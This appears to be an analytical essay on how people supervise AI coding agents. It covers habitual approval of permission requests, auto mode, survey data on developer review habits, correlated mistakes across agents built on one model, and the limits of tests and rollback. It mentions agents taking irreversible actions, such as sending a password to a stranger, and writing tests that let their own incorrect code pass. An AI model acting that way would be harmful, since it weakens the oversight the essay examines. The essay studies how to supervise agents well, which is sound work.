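There are other explanations. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code required approval by default, so some people may have changed the settings to suit themselves once they knew how. People who were wary of agents may also have stopped using the product before reaching 750 sessions. The higher rate of interruption suggests that experienced users were still paying attention, but it doesn't show that they interrupted at the right moments.

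Approval requests are a weak safeguard if people accept them out of habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of requests. This rate alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless. A better test would mix in some harmful requests and count how many of them users approve.

Anthropic has since changed the default for several of its plans to auto mode, which lets the agent work without asking for approval each time. The company reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested. Anthropic benefits when people use its agents for longer, so an outside comparison would be useful. But manual review is a reasonable baseline, because the realistic alternative to auto mode is approval by busy people rather than perfect review.

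People who review an agent's code carefully do not seem to be more careful about approving its actions. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61 percent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67 percent, which was not a significant difference. This matters because an action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code.

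Knowing about the risks did not seem to help either. People who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice were more likely to approve without close review than people who had not (70 percent versus 43 percent). The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents.

People might pay more attention to fewer, better-placed requests. When Wu and colleagues asked developers where agents should stop, 65 percent chose changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent chose ambiguous instructions. Each request also has to give the person something to judge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop (2026)* argues that keeping a person in the loop helps only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. The survey offers some support for this, since developers who inspected the exact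 code changes were less likely to let through several of the riskier kinds of action.

People can also make some decisions before the agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice (2026)* found that developers set limits to prevent particular mistakes and revised plans with the agent before it began. One limit can cover many actions without interrupting anyone, but it works only for mistakes the developer has foreseen.

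### Mistakes that agents share

Five agents built on one model may make the same mistakes, because they can misread an instruction in the same way or share a gap in their knowledge. In a small example from the aquarium task, the same system used an estimate for the same missing price in six of twelve runs.

Agreement between agents is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. If three agents each have a 10 percent chance of error and err independently, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. If they always err together, all three will be wrong one time in ten, and a supervisor who trusts their agreement will miss the error every time. Real agents probably fall between these two cases. Using a second agent as a reviewer has the same weakness, as the developers of the drone system GURU argued.

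A mistake that affects several agents at once could also disrupt the supervisor's schedule, as a power cut did for Waymo's remote assistants. If one change to a shared piece of software breaks the work of all five agents, five requests for help arrive together. This is in some ways easier to handle than with cars, because the agents can all wait.

### Work that can be paused, tested and undone

The best reason to think that people can supervise more software agents than vehicles is that the agents can wait. An agent that has stopped to ask a question does not run out of fuel or block a road. A developer can also give each agent a separate copy of the code, run automatic tests on the result and discard the copy if the work is bad. Mistakes matter less when they are easy to reverse, so the developer can leave an agent alone for longer than a pilot could leave an aircraft that might crash.

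This reply is strong when agents write code in a separate copy, but much weaker once an agent acts on the outside world. For example, nobody can take back a password that an agent has sent to a stranger. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists ways errors develop, including cases where restoring a system leaves some consequences in place. *When Agents Act Unwatched (2026)* argues that human oversight is not a meaningful control if the person arrives after the consequential change. When actions can't be undone, the supervisor is in much the same position as the Patriot operators who had seconds to veto a launch.

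Tests also have limits. Only 38 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey relied on automated tests or similar checks when reviewing an agent's code. An agent that has misunderstood the request may also write tests based on the same misunderstanding, so its incorrect code passes them.

Undoing a mistake also depends on finding it before other work builds on it. In October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from one of its models. The Rundown AI reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. Withdrawing the manuscripts was easy once somebody had found the error and traced what relied on it.

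A supervisor can use these differences to decide where to spend time. Agents could make reversible changes freely and leave them for later review, but stop before making permanent ones. Many developers seem to want something like this. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible effects. But the same command can be harmless in one place and permanent in another. Deleting old files from a spare copy of a project is reversible, but deleting them from the only copy of a customer's records may not be.
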